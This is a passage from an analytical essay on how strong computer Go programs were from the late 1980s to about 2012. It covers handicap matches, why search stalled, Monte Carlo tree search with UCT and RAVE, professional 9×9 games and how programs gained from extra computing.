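Gailly's results had more to do with practice. He had played many games against HandTalk and learned to exploit its weaknesses. Müller lists earlier stages of the same contest in which Gailly gave it 12, 13 and 14 stones, winning by 117 points at 14. He played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the tournament version. Wedd estimates that someone who keeps playing the same program can improve by nine stones or more against it, and he notes that the 1995 Ing opponents had played HandTalk only once before they lost to it at 13 stones. Gailly once lost to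 Go++ when he gave it nine stones, 11 fewer than in his win at 20, though the order of the two games is uncertain and the program may have improved between them.

If practice was worth nine stones to Gailly, his win at a 17-stone handicap would put HandTalk at about 12½ kyu against an opponent unfamiliar with it. Reviews of commercial programs, based on games at ordinary handicaps, suggest a similar level. The British Go Association reviewer, a 1 kyu, gave Many Faces nine stones in their first game at its highest level and won without much trouble. He thought it was weaker than 10 kyu and weaker than the previous year's HandTalk.

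HandTalk was advertised as holding a 4-kyu diploma from Japan. A reviewer gave the program nine stones in their first game and won by 241 points, according to an article that the user And reposted in the Go forum thread *useful or interesting facts*. He reckoned he could beat a real 4 kyu by about 100 points at the same handicap. The other 141 points are worth ten stones, which would make HandTalk about 14 kyu. That probably understates its strength, since margins this large usually mean that a few large groups died. The reviewer was still impressed, because HandTalk was the first program he had seen attempt a deliberate swindle.

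Most of this evidence fits a level of about 10 kyu for the best programs of the late 1990s better than it fits 5½ or 24½. The Ing matches probably made the programs look several ranks stronger than they were, because their opponents had so little experience playing programs.

This bias matters less for the rate of progress, because the foundation used mostly new opponents each time and the bias should have been similar from year to year. But it may not have been constant. In 1991 the three 5 dans lost every game to Goliath at 17 stones and won every game at 15. The program had to win at 17 stones before it could try for the next prize, so they presumably played the 15-stone games second, after seeing how it played. Some of the apparent two-stone difference may have come from their having already played the program once.

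### Fotland's estimates for the early years

The Ing games begin in 1988, and rated play on KGS gives useful figures only from 2005. For the years before 1988, Grace relied on what people in computer Go remembered or believed about the programs. Under the heading "Educated Guesswork", she plotted estimates by Fotland alongside others from Sensei's Library, a Go wiki. Her figure of one stone a year for three decades depends on these estimates for its earliest years.

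Fotland warned that data from before programs played on KGS was poor. Programs usually didn't enter human tournaments, so they never earned ratings. One exception was Nemesis. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, it became the first program to play in a human tournament when it entered one at the Massachusetts Go Club in the 1980s.

A 1983 article rated the best programs no stronger than 20 kyu. Goliath's 12½ kyu in 1991 would then be an improvement of 7½ ranks in eight years, or just under one a year, which agrees with Grace's figure. But if a program's apparent strength in 1997 could change by 14 ranks depending on who played it, an informal estimate from 1983 could easily be wrong by five, so the true rate for the 1980s could have been anywhere from about a third of a rank to more than one and a half ranks a year.

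## Why Go programs trailed chess programs, and the stall of 1998 to 2006

There is little evidence that Go programs got better at beating people in the nine or so years after HandTalk's win at 11 stones in 1997. Chess programs kept improving, and the leader of the SSDF list gained 484 points between the end of 1997 and the end of 2006. In a 2002 issue of the ICGA Journal, a periodical about computer games, the editor celebrated a drawn match that October between the program Deep Fritz and the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik. In the next editorial in the same issue, Keh-Hsun Chen, who developed the program Go Intellect, wrote that the strongest Go programs had reached only an intermediate amateur level.

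### How good the evidence for a stall is

Programs lost all nine games they played at nine stones from 1998 to 2000. If 11 stones had been a fair handicap in 1997 and programs had improved by a stone a year, they would have been one stone too weak for the prize in 1998, just strong enough in 1999 and one stone stronger than necessary in 2000. At the win rates in the revised European formula, their chance of losing all nine games would have been about 1 in 570. If HandTalk was lucky in 1997 and its fair handicap was really 13 stones, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. The Ing results therefore count strongly against progress of a stone a year in the late 1990s, but they are compatible with slower progress.

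After the prizes ended, hardly anyone tested programs against people. Wedd's list on computer-go.info has only three games between the last Ing match and 2006. In March 2001, at the Garosu Cup, Many Faces beat a Korean trainee professional who gave it 15 stones. If the trainee was about an amateur 6 dan, as Wedd assumes, the win suggests a level of 9½ kyu or better. HandTalk had already beaten similar opponents who gave it only 11 stones. In the second game, which Wedd dates to 2003 or earlier, Go++ beat the 5-kyu player Gailly with nine stones, which was not a demanding test either.

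Accounts conflict about the third game, played at Gifu in Japan in October 2005. Wedd, citing Fotland, lists it as a win for Many Faces with 15 stones against a 13-year-old 1 kyu, who Wedd thought might really be about 6 dan. But in *Gifu Exhibition game*, a mailing-list message, Fotland (2005) described an even game, which his program won by 3½ points. He had asked for three or four stones, but a professional who had watched the program's other games said they should play even. Fotland's message is the better evidence, since he was at the game and wrote about it the same day.

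An even win against a 1 kyu would be a large advance on anything from the 1990s, but Fotland did not believe his program was that strong. The boy played on stage while a professional commented on the game, and was so nervous that he backed away from fights and answered almost every move in the endgame. Fotland also thought Japanese ranks were inflated, and that the boy would be 3 or 4 kyu on the Internet Go Server. Another member of the list pointed out that a British Go Association reviewer, also a 1 kyu, could beat version 11 of Many Faces while giving it nine stones. The association's reviewer of version 9.0 had won at the same handicap, so the reviews show no obvious gain between those versions.

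Fotland was using a newer, experimental version at Gifu, and his tests of it are the best evidence against a complete stall. This version had beaten version 11 in 85 per cent of 40 games, by an average of 25 points, and he estimated that it was about two stones stronger. At 14 points a stone, the margin is consistent with his estimate. The win rate corresponds to a much bigger gain of 301 Elo points, or nearly five ranks at around 10 kyu. But games between programs with the same weaknesses probably exaggerate the difference, as Tomic argued about chess programs. Two stones is therefore the safer figure, and even that may be too high for games against people.

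Some progress may also have been hard to see. In *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000*, Müller judged that programs had become better at tactics and at assessing whether groups were safe, but that most tended to play peaceful games in which these skills rarely mattered. That style won games against other programs, but a strong human giving a nine-stone handicap has to start fights to catch up, and programs were still weak at fighting.

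The case for a stall is therefore good for 1998 to 2000 and weaker for the next five years, when few people were measuring.

Wedd wrote on computer-go.info that faster processors had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. At the rate he gave, one doubling every two years, processors became eight times faster in that period. Chess programs used the extra speed to look further ahead.

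### What a faster computer buys

People often attribute Go programs' lag behind chess programs to the branching factor, which is about 35 in chess and about 250 in Go. Chen, who put the figure for Go at over 200, concluded in the ICGA Journal that the whole-board search used by chess programs was ineffective in Go.

It is possible to work out how much this should matter. With good move ordering, each extra ply of alpha-beta search multiplies the work by about √*b*, where *b* is the branching factor, so a computer that is *s* times faster gains

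extra plies = log *s* / log √*b* = 2 log *s* / log *b*

| Game | Moves in a typical position | Extra work for one more ply | Plies gained from a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 35 | 5.9 times | 1.30 |
| Go, 9×9 board | about 50 | 7.1 times | 1.18 |
| Go, 19×19 board | 250 | 15.8 times | 0.83 |

The figure for the small board is based on the typical length of a game. If 60 moves reduce the number of empty points from 81 to 21, the average is 51. The same method gives 236 for a 250-move game on the full board, which is close to the usual figure.

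On the full board, a tenfold speed-up adds about two-thirds as much search depth as in chess. If each extra ply improved play equally in both games, faster computers would have improved Go programs about two-thirds as quickly as chess programs. Wedd reports almost no improvement from faster computers, and Go's larger branching factor alone cannot explain that.

Branching alone doesn't explain why Go programs were so weak, either. *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001), a survey by two researchers who had each written Go programs, reports that the chess machine Deep Thought examined about 500,000 positions a second. At that speed, a program can examine 90 million positions in three minutes, enough to search about ten plies in chess or between six and seven in Go if the move ordering is perfect. In Thompson's experiments with Belle, a chess program searching seven plies played at about 2,000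 points, the level of a strong club player. A similar depth should have produced a respectable Go player, but no program of the time could evaluate half a million Go positions a second and evaluate them well.

### The small board as a test

Go on a 9×9 board has the same rules as the full game but far fewer moves, which helps separate the effect of branching from the other difficulties. By the calculation above, a faster computer should help a 9×9 program about nine-tenths as much as it helps a chess program. If branching were the main obstacle, programs should have played 9×9 Go nearly as well as they played chess.

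Bouzy and Cazenave made a similar comparison using estimates by Victor Allis, a Dutch computer scientist. For each game Allis estimated how many positions can arise from the starting position, and how many positions the smallest tree that solves the game would contain:

| Game | Possible positions | Size of tree needed to solve it | Best programs around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10^17 | 10^32 | stronger than any person |
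| Othello | 10^30 | 10^58 | stronger than any person |
| Go, 9×9 | 10^40 | 10^85 | far weaker than the best people |
| Chess | 10^50 | 10^123 | at least equal to the best people |
| Go-moku, 15×15 | 10^100 | 10^80 | solved |
| Go, 19×19 | 10^160 | 10^400 | far weaker than the best people |

In the table, programs do worse as games get bigger, except at 9×9 Go and Go-moku. 9×9 Go is smaller than chess by both of Allis's measures, yet programs were weak at it. Go-moku, where the aim is to get five pieces in a row, has 225 possible first moves, but Allis worked out a winning strategy for it. A row of five is easy to recognise, and a player who threatens to complete one leaves the opponent very few sensible replies. The large number of legal moves therefore doesn't matter much, because a program can safely ignore most of them.

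It is hard to tell how weak the programs were at 9×9 Go. Wedd lists only two games between people and programs on that board before 2006. In 1986 a program by Du Gui Chong lost an even game to an unnamed opponent at an Ing event. In 1997 Many Faces, with a three-stone handicap, beat Janice Kim, the professional who had given HandTalk 25 stones on the full board. Three stones are a large head start on so small a board, and Kim was playing several other games at the same time. Bouzy and Cazenave had trouble even naming the best 9×9 program because there were so few competitions, though Go4++ topped an Internet ladder.

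Bouzy and Cazenave thought 9×9 Go was still difficult for programs because judging a Go position is difficult on a board of any size. They considered and rejected the explanation that programs played weakly because nobody had tried very hard, even though 9×9 Go had few competitions and people cared about it much less than about chess.

### Why counting stones does not work

In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a quick and fairly reliable estimate of who is winning. Go has no equally simple measure, because all stones are alike, both sides usually have about the same number on the board, and the result depends largely on which stones will survive.

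Bouzy and Cazenave called building an evaluation function "undoubtedly the biggest obstacle in Computer Go". They described chess programmers who wanted to try their search methods on Go, asked Go programmers for the evaluation function, and were surprised to learn that there wasn't a simple one. Every Go programmer had written a different function.

The obvious first attempt gives Black one point for each black stone and for each empty point with only black neighbours, and does the same for White. This is quick, and it is correct once the players have filled in the whole board. People stop long before that, because they can see which stones are doomed and which areas are secure. Bouzy and Cazenave estimated how long games last under each approach:

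| Board | Moves before people stop | Moves before the simple count is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 60 | 160 |
| 13×13 | 120 | 340 |
| 19×19 | 250 | 720 |

No alpha-beta search could look 160 plies ahead, even on the small board, so a program had to judge unfinished positions. Bouzy's program Indigo sorted the stones into groups, as other programs did, using small searches to check which chains an opponent could separate. It counted a group as dead only if the group had too few eyes, too little open space around it, no friendly group to join and no neighbouring enemy group it might overcome.

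When Indigo found a dead group, it changed the group's colour and merged it with the surrounding enemy stones. It then checked the board again, because the death of one group can make a neighbouring group safe. Once it found no more dead groups, it added up the points on each side.

A mistake about one group can therefore change much of the evaluation. Suppose Black has a group of ten stones that surrounds five empty points. The group is worth 15 points to Black if it is alive and 15 to White if it is dead. The difference of 30 points equals about two handicap stones, before counting any effect on neighbouring groups. A program that misjudges the group may play several moves trying to save stones that are already safe or lost.

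Searching deeper does not correct these errors as easily as it corrects tactical oversights in chess. Each evaluation includes searches, so the program can examine far fewer positions in the same time. Alpha-beta search also picks the line with the best score, which tends to favour positions that the evaluation function overrates. If the function is wrong by 30 points in one position out of a hundred, a search through thousands of positions will include many such errors, and some of them will affect which move the program chooses.

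Alpha-beta search did work in Go on narrow enough problems. Thomas Wolf's program Gotools used it to decide whether a single group could live. Bouzy and Cazenave reported that Gotools could solve problems of amateur 5-dan difficulty, and it once found an error in a published dictionary of such problems. But it needed groups that were completely enclosed, with no more than 13 empty points, and few groups in real games are like that. Another program, by David Wolfe, found a sequence one point better than the professionals' in certain late endgame positions, where the remaining areas no longer affect each other. In these special cases a program has few moves to consider and a definite result to aim for, so they do not show whether the number of moves or the difficulty of evaluation matters more. The 9×9 board is a better test, and it suggests that evaluation was the larger problem.

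### Why adding knowledge became harder

The difficulty of evaluating positions explains why Go programs played at a low level and gained little from faster computers, but not why they improved between 1991 and 1997 and then apparently slowed down. The most likely reason for that pattern is their reliance on hand-written knowledge.

Early additions of knowledge improved the programs a lot because they had started with so little. Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004) wrote that programs based on knowledge were "very difficult to improve". They explained that a hand-written set of rules for proposing moves takes almost no computing time, but is never complete and always contains errors.

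One difficulty is that each rule affects the others. Bouzy and Cazenave gave the example of rules for connecting stones. If a program gives too much weight to connection, it joins all its groups first, even when a much bigger move is available elsewhere. The programmer can reduce the weight, but then the program may leave stones unconnected that it used to protect. With 100 rules there are 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and with 200 there are 19,900. Most pairs never cause trouble, but the programmer has to find the ones that do, usually by playing many test games.

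Many of the rules were only approximations. To save time, some programs estimated the number of eyes in an enclosed area from the length of its boundary. They assumed at most one eye if the length was under six and at least two if it was over ten. This rule was usually right, but opponents could learn where it failed.

Fotland's message about the Gifu game shows how uneven a program's skills could still be after about two decades of work. He thought Many Faces was about 1 kyu in life and death, the endgame and standard corner sequences, but much weaker in the opening and early middle game. During the game it blundered in an invasion, an attempt to live inside the opponent's area. Fotland wrote that this was a known fault in its evaluation and that he had expected the invasion to fail. Further work on life and death would have helped little while the program kept making such mistakes.

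This explanation also fits what Wedd observed about processors. If a rule wrongly classifies a group as dead, a faster computer only reaches the same wrong answer sooner. Faster machines should have helped more in the early years, when programmers had to leave out useful checks that took too long. Bouzy and Cazenave still listed response time as a problem in 2001, and more speed would still have helped the small local searches. But by then wrong or missing knowledge probably weakened programs more than lack of time did.

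Secrecy may have slowed progress in Go further. Most commercial Go programmers did not publish their methods, and Bouzy and Cazenave had to rely partly on personal messages to describe them. Someone starting a new program had to rediscover much of what others already knew. Chess programmers had a similar problem. Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, said in an interview quoted by Grace that two decades earlier chess programmers had to invent every part of a program from scratch. But the central method of chess programs, alpha-beta search, was public and benefited automatically from faster computers, and Go programmers had no comparable method to share.

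### Effort and money

Chess also attracted more money. IBM paid for Deep Blue, and chess computers and programs had a large market. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review for *Science*, the computer scientist John McCarthy described Deep Blue's victory as the culmination of 22 years of engineering. Wedd dates heavy investment in Go by large corporations to about 2016. The Ing Foundation offered large handicap prizes, but programs won only 700,000 Taiwanese dollars in total, about US$25,000.

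Computer Go had nonetheless received considerable attention. Chen reported in 2002 that over 50 programs had entered tournaments, researchers had written more than a dozen doctoral theses on computer Go, and the Japanese government had included a Go program in its Fifth Generation project, a national computer research programme. According to a book review in the same issue of the ICGA Journal, Müller's survey of the field cited 104 papers.

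Small teams were common in both games. Grace found that individuals, pairs or university groups had written most Go programs, though most of her examples date from after 2006. Two people built the chess machine Belle. IBM's spending cannot explain the rise of about fifty points a year on the SSDF list, because the list covered programs and machines that people could buy.

The timing is also evidence against the idea that lack of effort caused the stall. According to Wedd, a few amateurs wrote the early Go programs, but from about 1990 a growing number of people worked on computer Go full time. If the number of programmers had been the main limit, progress should have sped up in the late 1990s. More money would probably have produced somewhat better programs sooner, but much of it would have gone into writing more rules.

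McCarthy complained instead, in a passage quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, that chess programs reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He thought competition and commerce had taken precedence over using chess to study intelligence, as if geneticists had devoted themselves to racing fruit flies. If he was right, decades of work on chess had produced little understanding that could help with Go, where computation alone was not enough.

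Go programmers had mostly taken the opposite approach. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, many people long believed that fast search of the whole board with little Go knowledge could not succeed against experts, so much of the work went into imitating what experts know. There was already evidence against that belief on the 9×9 board, where Bouzy and Cazenave reported that a very simple program with hardly any Go knowledge beat classical and much more complex programs. It used a Monte Carlo method, which judges a position by averaging the results of random games played from it. That result weakens their own reply to the suggestion that 9×9 Go had not received enough study, because programmers had worked hard on evaluating positions but few had tried using random games to do it.

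## Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 to 2010, and what extra computing then bought

In 1993 Bernd Brügmann, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute in Munich, wrote a Go program that judged moves by playing random games. Few people took it seriously. In 2006 other programmers combined random games with a search tree, and within about two years all the leading Go programs worked this way. The new method did not need a hand-written evaluation function, and it made much better use of faster computers.

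### From random games to a search tree

*Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) described a program called Gobble that used almost no Go knowledge beyond the rules. To judge a move, Gobble finished the game many times with nearly random moves for both sides and averaged the scores. Programmers now call each of these quick games a playout. Gobble's one rule of thumb was never to fill one of a group's last two eyes, because random players would otherwise keep killing their own safe groups.

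Brügmann's computer took about a minute to run the several hundred playouts Gobble used for a move. He estimated Gobble's strength at about 25 kyu on the 9×9 board, somewhat better than a human beginner. He based this on 20 games against Many Faces, in which Gobble needed a handicap of two or three stones to have a chance.

Part of the problem was speed, because the error in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of playouts. If the scores vary by about 100 points, a program needs about 10,000 playouts to estimate the average to within one point.

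More playouts could not correct Gobble's other main fault, a tendency to make pointless threats. Suppose a move by Black threatens a white group, and only one of White's 40 possible replies saves it. Black wins 10 per cent of playouts after the correct reply and 70 per cent after any other. If White replies at random, Black's threat appears to win 68.5 per cent of the time, but it wins only 10 per cent against an opponent who finds the correct reply.

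A program can avoid this mistake by searching the first few moves properly and using playouts only after that, as Bruno Bouzy's program Indigo did. The 2005 version searched three plies deep and kept only the seven most promising moves in each position. It could therefore discard a good move because its early playouts went badly.

Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, described a program that never discarded a move completely. His Crazy Stone gave more playouts to the moves that looked best and fewer to the rest, and it updated the tree after every playout. He tested it on the 9×9 board in matches of 100 games:

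| Crazy Stone's time per game | Opponent | Crazy Stone's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Indigo, with 8 minutes | 61% |
| 4 minutes | GNU Go 3.6 | 25% |
| 8 minutes | GNU Go 3.6 | 32% |
| 16 minutes | GNU Go 3.6 | 36% |

GNU Go, a free program based on hand-written knowledge, was still stronger than Crazy Stone, although it used only about 22 seconds a game. It usually won through tactics that were too deep for Crazy Stone to find. Coulom thought Crazy Stone won its games by evaluating the whole board better.

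Coulom described his margins of about five percentage points as 95 per cent confidence intervals, but they are about one standard error, so the real intervals are about twice as wide. The result against Indigo still favours Crazy Stone. The improvement with more time against GNU Go is less certain, because the win rate rose from 25 to 36 per cent over two doublings of time, a gain of about 90 Elo points with a standard error of about 54.

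### The four steps and the UCT rule

Also in 2006, *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, by Kocsis and Szepesvári, presented a simpler rule for dividing playouts among moves, called UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"). MoGo, by Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud, was the first Go program to use UCT, according to their report *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go*.

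A program using UCT repeats four steps thousands of times before it plays a move:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the tree downward, using the UCT rule to choose a move at each position.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. It finishes the game from there with a playout.
4. It goes back up the path it followed and adds the result to the record of every position on it.

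When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best record or, in many versions, the one with the most playouts.

The rule in the first step comes from a problem about slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and wants to play the best one as often as possible, but has to try the others to find out which it is. UCT treats the legal moves in each position as the machines. It chooses the move with the highest value of

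win rate + *c* × √(ln *t* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of playouts that move has had, *t* is the number for all moves in the position, and *c* controls how much the program explores. The added term is large for moves the program has hardly tried, and it shrinks as their playouts accumulate.

Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, a set of slides, gives win counts for three moves after 30 playouts. With *c* = 1, the rule gives:

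| Move | Wins | Win rate | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 9 | 0.333 | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| B | 2 of 6 | 0.333 | 0.753 | 1.086 |
| C | 9 of 15 | 0.600 | 0.476 | 1.076 |

The program tries B next, even though C has won far more often, because six playouts give little information about B. If B loses, its total falls to 0.986 and the program returns to C. If B wins, its total rises to 1.129 and B gets another playout. With *c* = 0.5, the program would have chosen C straight away.

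The rule also corrects Gobble's tendency to overvalue threats. When it is White's turn in the tree, the program counts wins for White, so the reply that saves the group will soon have the best record and get most of the playouts. If that reply gets 90 per cent of them, the apparent value of Black's threat falls from 68.5 to 16 per cent.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing the wrong move falls to zero as the number of playouts grows. The proof does not show that UCT will find the right move in Go within a reasonable time. They tested UCT on artificial games, including one of eight moves with eight choices at each. To find the right move, UCT needed about as many playouts as alpha-beta search needed final positions, and sometimes fewer if a small error rate was acceptable. These games were short enough for alpha-beta to search to the end, so its usual difficulty in Go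 did not arise.

### How playouts replaced the evaluation function

Counting stones and surrounded points gives the right score once the players have filled in the board, but alpha-beta search could not reach that stage. A playout follows only one line of play, so it can reach the end of the game, where the count works.

The program then uses the average result of many playouts as its evaluation. If a doubtful group survives in 80 per cent of them, the program treats it as probably alive, without any rules about eyes or escape routes. Playouts can still misjudge a group, but as the tree grows, the program starts them from later positions, where the group's fate may be clearer, a remedy that hand-written functions lacked.

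Programmers still had to decide how to calculate a position's value from the moves that follow it. Ordinary search uses the value of the best move, but with few playouts the move with the best average is often just the luckiest, so the value tends to be too high. Averaging all the playouts tends to make it too low, because the average includes the bad moves the program tried.

Coulom measured both errors on 1,500 positions by checking whether the estimates changed when he doubled the number of playouts. After 128 playouts, using the best move's value overestimated positions by 37 points on average, while using the plain average underestimated them by 3.3 points. He designed a mixture of the two that underestimated them by 1.4 points. By 262,144 playouts, all three methods were off by no more than 0.6 points on average. His later slides used the plain average, as Kocsis and Szepesvári did,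 so the mixture was probably not essential.

In a June 2010 message quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Go* (2018), Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela, said the main breakthrough was learning how to pass an uncertain Monte Carlo score back up the search tree. He saw little difference between the search trees of the best chess and Go programs of the time, because both searched promising moves deeply and the others very little.

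### Making it work on the full board

In 2006, Coulom did not think it was reasonable to search the whole 19×19 board in this way. A typical 9×9 position has about 50 legal moves, so trying every reply to every move once takes 2,500 playouts, compared with 62,500 on the full board with 250 moves. Completely random playouts would also be about four and a half times as long on the larger board, so the same shallow search would take over 100 times as much computing.

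MoGo's programmers made each playout more informative by favouring moves that matched small patterns of stones, while keeping a random element. They reported that this improved the program significantly, and also described ways to leave out poor moves on large boards.

GNU Go later added playouts that used patterns to choose moves, according to its documentation. The program looked up a weight for each legal move, based on the eight neighbouring points, any captures, whether the move endangered the player's own stones, and how close it was to the previous move. It then chose a move at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If three moves had weights of 8, 1 and 1, it played the first one 80 per cent of the time. One set of weights imitated the early versions of MoGo.

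Another improvement let the program learn about many moves from a single playout. In *Monte Carlo Go*, Brügmann had credited a move whenever its player was the first to occupy that point, whether on move 5 or move 50. If capturing a certain stone helps Black at almost any time, every playout in which Black captures it is evidence for capturing it now.

Gelly and Silver's *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* added a similar estimate, called rapid action value estimation (RAVE), to the tree search. If a program runs 1,000 playouts from a position with 250 legal moves, each move is the first move of only four playouts on average. But if Black is the first to play on about half the empty points in each playout, RAVE has about 500 results for each of Black's moves.

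RAVE can be badly wrong when timing matters. A move that saves a group now may be useless 20 moves later, after the group has died. Programs therefore combine the two estimates:

value = (1 − β) × the move's own win rate + β × its RAVE win rate

The weight β starts near 1 and falls toward 0 as the move collects its own results. Suppose a player has won two of the six playouts that started with a move, and 300 of the 500 in which the player made that move at any point. With β at 0.8, the move's value is 0.55. Without RAVE it would be 0.33, and the program might not try the move again for a long time.

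Neither estimate helps with a position the program has just reached. In *Achieving Master Level Play in 9 x 9 Computer Go*, Gelly and Silver (2008) gave such positions a starting value from a function with a million yes-or-no features and learned weights. In their earlier paper, they had also used a learned function to choose the moves in playouts, which worked better than choosing them at random.

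Programs could also learn from records of human games. At each move, the program noted which pattern the player chose and which others were available. It gave high weights to patterns that strong players usually chose when available. Coulom's *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* describes a library of about 30,000 automatically generated patterns, which Crazy Stone used both in playouts and to cut branches from its search tree.

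Go knowledge was therefore still useful, but it no longer had to be as complete or accurate. A bad weight makes the playouts somewhat less realistic, but the tree search can often correct the result.

Crazy Stone won the 9×9 event at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, an international competition between programs. MoGo won the full-board event in 2007, a year after Coulom doubted that Monte Carlo tree search would work on a board that size.

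### Games against professionals on the 9×9 board

The first professional to play one of the new programs was Guo Juan, a 5 dan, in June 2007. She beat MoGo 2–1 in fast games, apparently without komi. In September 2008 Crazy Stone beat O Meien, a 9 dan, in a single game without komi. Giving up about seven points is a large concession on so small a board, so games at normal komi are a better test. These are the even games between professionals and programs from 2008 to 2010 listed by computer-go.info:

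| Date | Professional | Program | Processor cores | Program's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | MoGo | 256 in one game | 1 of 3 |
| September 2008 | Chun-Hsun Chou, 9 dan | MoGo | not listed | 0 of 2 |
| February 2009 | Chou and two others | MoGo | 640 | 1 of 8 |
| May 2009 | Taranu | MoGo | not listed | 1 of 4 |
| August 2009 | Chou | MoGo and Fuego | 640 and 80 | 1 of 3 |
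| August 2009 | Fan Hui, 2 dan | MoGo | 16 | 1 of 3 |
| October 2009 | Chou | MoGo | 128 | 1 of 3 |
| December 2009 | Chun Poong Jho, 8 dan | MoGo | 64 | 1 of 2 |
| February 2010 | Nam Chi-hyeuong, 1 dan | Zen | 8 | 1 of 1 |
| July 2010 | Chou and Ping-Chiang Chou, 4 dan | MoGo and Fuego | 120 and 110 | 2 of 8 |
| July 2010 | Taranu | MoGo | 512 | 0 of 1 |

The programs won 10 of the 38 games, or 26 per cent. The professionals were about 180 points stronger by the Elo formula, with a standard error of about 65. Some of the professionals' wins were close. Chou wrote that he was shocked to find his position already lost at move 11 of his first game in 2008, which he won by setting a trap.

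*Current Frontiers in Computer Go*, by Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, reported on the August 2009 event where Chou played MoGo and Fuego, and judged 9×9 programs "very close to the best human level". That was somewhat generous, since Chou won 13 of his 16 games in the table. Still, it was a large advance from around 2000, when Bouzy and Cazenave placed 9×9 programs far below the best people.

The programs did no better in 2011, when they won 19 of 67 games (28 per cent) against professionals at events in Taiwan. In November 2012 Zen lost all six of its games against three professionals. Some of the programs' improvement may have been hidden because professionals were learning how to play against them. At the February 2009 event, every player who had both a win and a loss against MoGo lost the first game and won the rest.

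### What twice as many playouts bought

Programmers could measure how much a faster computer would help by changing how many playouts a program ran for each move. Grace describes two such experiments on Go programs.

Don Dailey's 2008 study tested MoGo, one of the best programs of the time, and FatMan, a much weaker one, at a series of levels. At the lowest level, MoGo had 64 playouts a move and FatMan had 1,024, which made them about equally strong. Each higher level doubled the number for both. In 2011, Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly published similar tests of their program Pachi, varying the number of playouts and measuring its Elo rating in games against another Go program.

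The results were similar for all three programs. Doubling the playouts added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less at higher levels. Grace calculated that a program would win about 65 per cent of games against a copy with half the computing power. A sixfold speed-up added about 260 points.

Go programs gained at least as much from a doubling in computing as chess programs, for which the gain was an estimated 39 to 77 Elo points. Elo points in the two games describe different groups of players, but the comparison shows that extra speed now helped Go programs beat other programs about as much as it did in chess. Wedd had seen little benefit from faster processors in the years just before.

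Dailey's starting levels also show how much program design mattered. FatMan needed 16 times as many playouts as MoGo, or four doublings, to reach the same strength. If each doubling was worth about 100 points, MoGo would have been roughly 400 points stronger with the same number of playouts. Its advantage at equal computing time may have been smaller, because playouts that check patterns take longer.

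Baudiš and Gailly also tested Pachi on groups of computers without fast shared memory, and adding computers brought smaller gains than these figures suggest. A likely reason is that UCT uses earlier results to choose the next playout, so computers that have not yet exchanged results may spend time on moves that another computer's playouts have already shown to be bad.

### Whether the gains carried over to people

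The Go experiments measured strength only against other programs, and people disputed whether programs gained as much against humans. Critics had raised the same doubt about chess programs years before, claiming that extra speed might gain 200 points against other programs and almost nothing against people.

They were wrong about chess, since programs went on to beat the world champion. But games between programs did seem to exaggerate progress, by about a sixth of the gain in the 1990s if the corrections to the SSDF list are right. If the proportion was the same in Go, a gain of 100 points against other programs would have been worth about 83 against people.

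The loss could have been larger in Go because the new programs shared weaknesses that people could exploit but other programs usually could not. Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, note that many programs played badly when there were several fights at once. Many also misjudged seki, in which opposing groups both survive because neither side can attack without losing its own stones. If most playouts misjudge such a position, doubling the number of playouts may only make the program more confident in the wrong answer.

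But the new programs were harder to exploit than HandTalk had been. Wedd points out on computer-go.info that their play is partly random, so an opponent can't count on them to repeat a blunder.

The 9×9 games give a rough check on the estimate that each doubling of computing power adds 100 rating points. Running on 16 cores, MoGo won one of three games against Fan Hui, a 2 dan. Six months earlier, on 640 cores, it had won one of four against professionals of 1 and 2 dan. Forty times as many cores is 5.3 doublings, which should add about 530 points and raise a program's win rate from a third to about 90 per cent.

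MoGo came nowhere near that, but seven games are too few to estimate the gain reliably. The version that played Fan Hui was newer, and its 640 cores were spread across the many separate machines of a supercomputer, so they were probably worth less than 530 points even against other programs. The March 2008 match against Taranu suggests that extra computing did help, since MoGo won only the one game of three in which its 256-core computer worked.

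## Ranks gained on Internet servers and against professionals, to 2012

From 2006, the best evidence of how Go programs did against people comes from Internet servers, where some programs played thousands of rated games. The highest rank a program held on the KGS server rose from 1 dan around mid-2009 to 6 dan in early 2012. Over roughly the same period, the smallest handicap with which a program had beaten a professional fell from nine stones to four. By these records, programs improved by between 0.9 and 2.4 ranks a year, depending on which games and program versions one counts.

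### How a server turns games into a rank

For an even game between players A and B, KGS's *Rating System Math* gives

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(rank of B − rank of A)))

This is the Elo formula with ranks in place of points. The number *k* sets how much a difference of one rank changes the chance of winning, and KGS varies it with the strength of the players. In a handicap game, the server lowers White's rank by one for each stone. A 3 dan who gives three stones therefore counts as a 1 kyu playing an even game.

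KGS rates a player by finding the rank that makes the player's results most likely. Suppose a newcomer has beaten a 9 kyu and lost to a 1 kyu. A higher rank makes the win more likely but the loss less likely, and the two results together are most likely at 5 kyu. KGS adds a question mark to a rank this uncertain, because the newcomer could easily be anywhere from 8 kyu to 2 kyu.

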